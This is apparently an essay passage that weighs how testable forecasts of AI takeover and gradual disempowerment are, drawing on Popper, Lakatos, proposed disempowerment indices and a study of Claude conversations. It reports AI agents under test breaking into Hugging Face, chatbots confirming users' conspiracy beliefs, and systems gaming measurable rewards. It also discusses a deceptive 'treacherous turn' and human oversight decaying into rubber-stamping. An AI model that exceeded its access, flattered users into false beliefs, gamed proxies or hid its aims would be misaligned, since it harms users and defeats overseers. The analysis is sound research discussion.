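| What happens by 2100 | Probability | "There will be a sudden takeover" | "There will be a sudden takeover or gradual disempowerment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | 5% | True | True |
| Gradual disempowerment | 10% | False | True |
| Neither | 85% | False | False |

The forecaster gives the narrow claim a 95 per cent chance of being false and the wide claim an 85 per cent chance. The wide claim is safer and less informative, but anyone alive in 2100 could still refute it. It would be much harder to refute if the forecaster kept adding outcomes to it. If it also counted some other lasting harm from AI that had a 70 per cent chance of happening, it would have only a 15 per cent chance of being false.

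Removing the date from a prediction makes it harder to test than adding an alternative outcome does. Nobody can refute "AI will one day cause a catastrophe" by waiting, because the catastrophe could still come later. Popper made a similar point about unrestricted claims that something exists. A failed search for a white raven does not show that there is none anywhere.

A prediction with a date but no threshold is not much easier to test. Someone who says that people will have lost significant influence by 2050 can decide in 2050 what "significant" means. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis has this problem because she left the critical thresholds to later research. The claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is also hard to test. It gives no date and applies only if somebody builds a superintelligence, so only a superintelligence that leaves people alive could refute it outright.

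To bet on a forecast, people have to name a date. In the same EA Forum discussion, a sceptic offered to bet up to $10,000 against AI arriving soon. A worried reader pointed out that winning would be worthless to someone who was dead or living in unlimited abundance, so the sceptic would have to pay first. They discussed a bet in which the sceptic pays $1,000 now and, if the world is still recognisable at the end of 2034, gets back twice as much, adjusted for stock market growth. This would test their views about timing but not a forecast of catastrophe, because extinction and utopia would settle the bet in the same way.

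### Warning signs

A claim about 2100 is more useful if people can test part of it before then. The gradual accounts are easier to test early because they describe changes that should appear along the way. Before a "treacherous turn", an AI would behave well for years, as a safe AI would, so people could learn little from its behaviour.

For example, suppose someone puts the chance that gradual disempowerment is under way at 30 per cent. If it is, they think there is an 80 per cent chance that by 2035 government offices run mostly by AI will serve the public noticeably worse than similar offices run by people. If it isn't, they put that chance at 40 per cent. Seeing the difference should raise their estimate to about 46 per cent, and not seeing it should lower the estimate to about 13 per cent.

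Defenders of the sudden story sometimes reply that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is about one in a billion billion. That is true, but physicists know the half-life because they have watched many such atoms decay. People who know an endpoint usually also know something about the path. An astronomer who knows that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where it will be next month.

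The gradual accounts lose some of their advantage if the path to catastrophe looks pleasant. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, compared people to a turkey that gets more evidence each time it is fed that the farmer is on its side, while it is being fattened up to be eaten. In Wiblin's highlights from the interview, Duvenaud expects goods and services to become cheaper, perhaps for a long time, before land or energy becomes scarce.

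Rising living standards would therefore not refute his account, and falling ones might come too late to be a useful warning. A better test would examine the link between being needed and being well treated, which the argument relies on from the beginning. Researchers could compare institutions that automated early with similar ones that automated late. If the early ones kept responding to complaints, votes and protests just as well, that would count strongly against the claim that institutions neglect people they no longer need, however rich everyone was.

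### Measures of disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues suggested measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the amount of money AI spends without supervision, and the proportion of popular culture that people still create. They admitted that it is hard to tell how well most social systems serve people, because there is no outside standard to compare them with.

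These measures could refute the forecast that AI will replace people. If AI were better and cheaper than people at most work, and companies still left nearly all major decisions to human managers, competition would be weaker than the argument requires. But the measures can't show that replacement is harmful. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes this objection to many proposals, noting that programmers who let AI write all their code haven't necessarily lost any power that matters.

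The same post suggests testing whether people who supervise AI merely rubber-stamp its decisions. Testers would send them examples they ought to reject and count how many they let through. Suppose the supervisors catch 90 of 100 planted errors one year and 30 of 100 three years later. They would have lost most of their control over the system while formally keeping the same role. If they still caught 90, that would count against the claim that human oversight becomes an empty formality. A commenter added that such tests look for the failures testers expect, and would miss an organisation whose staff notice errors but keep quiet for fear of legal liability.

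Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours in August 2025 that some of his co-authors, including the head of the forecasting site Metaculus, were trying to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index. They wanted to turn vague claims about lost influence into concrete questions that experts and superforecasters could answer with probabilities. At the time, anyone who disagreed with the argument had to write a paper or go on a podcast.

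Good questions are hard to find. Duvenaud had suggested tracking sexually transmitted diseases, because a sharp fall might mean people had withdrawn into virtual reality and stopped meeting one another. But it might also mean public health had improved. Another candidate was whether humans receive more than 10 per cent of GDP. He expected people to fight over any measure with so much at stake, and human-machine hybrids might demand to count as human. If they succeeded, the human share could look high even if most of it went to machines.

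An index could still refute particular forecasts. If forecasters in 2026 gave an 80 per cent chance that some measure of human influence would halve by 2035, and such predictions kept failing, they would seem to understand the process poorly. Duvenaud is also helping to train language models only on text written before a certain year, such as 1930, to see how well they predict the headlines of the following decade. This could show which kinds of forecast deserve trust, if no later information leaks into the training text. He agreed that a method could pass this test and still fail in a future that changes faster than the past did.

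An index cannot settle what people should want. Duvenaud put the chance of doom by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, defining doom as the destruction of almost everything he values. He said his figure would be only 5 to 10 per cent if he thought a future of competing, thriving successors was good in itself. So 60 to 75 percentage points of his estimate depend on how he judges those successors.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* estimates the number of years until the loss becomes irreversible. It assumes that institutions lose 8 per cent of their capacity a year, a rate based on research into how organisations learn. If capacity simply shrank at that rate, it would halve in about eight years. It would halve in about 23 years at 3 per cent and in about four years at 15 per cent, the lowest and highest rates the paper considers.

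The evidence for the rate is also mixed. One of the studies behind it found that people who relied on AI lost 10 to 15 per cent of a skill each month, which would be more than 70 per cent over a year if it continued. A missed date would therefore refute the chosen rate, but someone could still defend the general claim by choosing another rate.

### Evidence from conversations with Claude

The largest attempt at measurement so far looks at individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and two of their co-authors, including Duvenaud, had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

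In their definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't match their values. Losing a skill doesn't count unless the person needed it to form accurate beliefs, make their own value judgements or act on their values, so someone who has GPS isn't disempowered by losing the ability to navigate by the stars.

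The researchers could not see most users' real values, so they mainly measured the potential for harm. A small AI model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential for harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The ratings covered conversations that could distort someone's picture of reality and those in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. They also covered conditions that might make harm more likely, including emotional attachment and distress.

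| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis | About 0.3% |

About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with below 1 per cent of those about software. In some cases Claude had confirmed users' beliefs that a conspiracy was following them. Other users regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and one complaint was "it wasn't me".

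Sharma and colleagues calculated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort reality. Because such conversations are so rare, even a low error rate in the classifier could greatly inflate the count. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, about two-thirds of those 76,000 would be false alarms. The researchers report that more than 95 per cent of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's. On a four-level scale, that is a loose test, since a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

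The study's other limits could make the true rates higher or lower. It covers one company's chatbot, and other chatbots may behave differently or attract different users. It also looks at each conversation separately, so it misses anyone who regrets following the advice but never returns to complain.

To look for a trend, the researchers analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose, especially after May 2025, although it stayed below 10 per cent. It rose even within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't explain the whole increase. But people who rate conversations aren't typical users, and more vulnerable people may have started giving ratings. As models improved, users may also have had fewer ordinary failures to complain about,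 which would have made these cases a larger share of the sample.

If the rates fell in representative samples while chatbot use grew, that would be evidence against the claim that ordinary use steadily makes people's judgement worse. The data could not refute gradual disempowerment, because it concerns influence over institutions. The researchers say that even a prisoner can be empowered in their sense if he understands his situation and acts on his own values. A whole population without political power could therefore score perfectly on their measure.

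They do suggest how the two kinds of disempowerment might be connected. People working with AI may outcompete people working alone, and if their work reflects the AI's values more than their own, more and more of the economy and culture could drift away from what people want. Testing this would require comparing the work of people who use AI with that of people working alone, which the study did not do.

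### Whether the wider accounts predicted anything new

Popper's colleague Imre Lakatos thought scientists rarely abandon a theory because of one failure and usually amend it instead. He asked whether the amendment predicts anything new. When Uranus strayed from its expected path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet. They calculated where to look, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, which nobody ever found. An amendment that only accommodates known facts is a sign of what Lakatos called a degenerating research programme.

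The best candidate for a new prediction is Christiano's 2019 argument that AI would become much better at hitting easily measured targets than at giving people what they really want. A thumbs up is one such target, and Sharma and colleagues found that users gave it more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Users who had apparently come to believe something false also gave high ratings, while those who had acted against their values gave low ones, probably because they had noticed doing so. The story of sudden takeover gave no particular reason to expect this pattern.

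However, researchers had seen machines exploit badly chosen targets long before. A participant in the discussion of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* cited a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. In 2004, a Lego robot rewarded for staying on a track learned to go back and forth along one straight section. Christiano added the prediction that the problem would spread to products and institutions that millions of people use.

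Another experiment by Sharma and colleagues gave a weaker result. Developers often train chatbots with a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and had such a model choose among them. When the model had more answers to choose from, it did not choose disempowering ones much more or much less often. A simple version of Christiano's argument would suggest that it should choose them much more often.

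The wider accounts therefore do somewhat better on Lakatos's test than their critics might expect, but only for the early steps. Nothing observed so far tests whether the damage will become permanent. Barnett and colleagues think companies will keep finding and fixing faults in their systems, as they have since the first GPT models. A useful test would be to measure how long companies take to fix a fault once it is widely known. If people are gradually losing control, fixes should become slower or less effective, even for faults that nobody defends.

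### Longtermists and outcomes other than extinction

The suspicion that people switch to a new danger when the old one looks less likely also applies to priorities. Longtermists believe that influencing the very distant future is one of the most important things people can do now. In an EA Forum discussion, one of them observed that a decade ago they focused on events that could kill everyone, but many now worry about outcomes that people would survive, such as a small group using AI to seize extreme power. She found this puzzling because few had explained the change. The effects of most attempts to influence the distant future fade, but preventing extinction clearly has lasting effects.

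The people she asked gave three reasons based on changes in the world. AI systems had turned out to understand human goals quite well, which made an alien superintelligence seem less likely. Progress had been continuous and fairly fast, so ambitious people had time to see that controlling AI would be valuable, but governments perhaps didn't have time to stop them. The United States government also seemed more hostile to safety laws and less respectful of the separation of powers than they had expected.

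She also considered explanations that would not justify the change. Turmoil at OpenAI had made its leaders' pursuit of power more vivid, and American politics had become more divided. The coalition working on AI safety had grown to include people who care little about the distant future and find a seizure of power more believable than extinction. She remained unsure how far to change her own priorities.

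This is better evidence for the critics' suspicion than the arguments of 2019 were, because one of the reasons is that the older danger looks less likely. But the longtermists changed what they work on while keeping the same definition of existential catastrophe. A permanent tyranny would have met Bostrom's 2002 definition if it destroyed most of humanity's potential.

One reply came closer to dilution. Its author put the chance of an event by 2100 that stops life from Earth ever spreading to the stars at less than 1 per cent, because a misaligned AI would probably spread there itself, but put the chance of an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation at more than 50 per cent. As worded, the second figure includes events that make the future better, so it isn't an estimate of risk. The author also reported a survey of 16 people at a meeting on existential security,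 who ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power above misaligned AI. The sample is too small to show what longtermists in general think.

Others in the discussion still thought extinction was the most likely result if AI disempowered people. Their opponents replied that keeping some humans alive would take almost no resources, so some would survive if even a few AIs cared slightly about them. Neither side proposed an observation that could settle the disagreement in advance.

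### Sorting four cases

The practical differences between the framings are easier to see when applied to the same cases. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This isn't a catastrophe under any of the framings, because nobody lost anything permanently. It counts as a brief loss of control, and it might be one of the disruptions that accumulate in Kasirzadeh's hypothesis.

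A falling labour share of income is a weak warning sign of gradual disempowerment. The share fell in the United States in the early 2000s, before modern AI. Also, as Davidson argued, the income workers lose may go to humans who own capital.

The third case is a permanent oligarchy, in which a few owners of AI rule forever while everyone else lives comfortably but has no say. As with the immortal dictator in the discussion of Christiano's estimates, humanity would keep control while most people lost it. Extinction counts as a catastrophe whatever causes it, so the framings differ only about how and when it would happen.

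| Framing | Break-in at Hugging Face | Falling labour share | Permanent oligarchy of AI owners | Extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive strategic advantage | Not a takeover | Not a takeover | A takeover if the owners gained power through such a lead; a catastrophe if they waste most of humanity's potential | A catastrophe; fits this route if one actor's lead made it possible |
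| Point of no return | Not passed, because people could still respond | Not passed unless people can no longer respond | Passed once nobody could prevent or undo it; a catastrophe only if the future is drastically worse | Passed before the deaths, when people lost their last chance to prevent them |
| Graded control | A small, temporary loss | No loss for humanity if people own the capital | No loss for humanity as a species, but a nearly total loss for most people | Total loss |
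| Accumulative risk | One disruption among many | A possible strain on society | Not a catastrophe unless it leads to unrecoverable collapse | A catastrophe; fits this route if smaller disruptions made society too weak to survive |
| Gradual disempowerment | Weak evidence, because AI did not replace anyone | A warning sign | Fits for most people, but a few humans keep their influence | A catastrophe; fits this route if people lost the means to live as AI replaced them |
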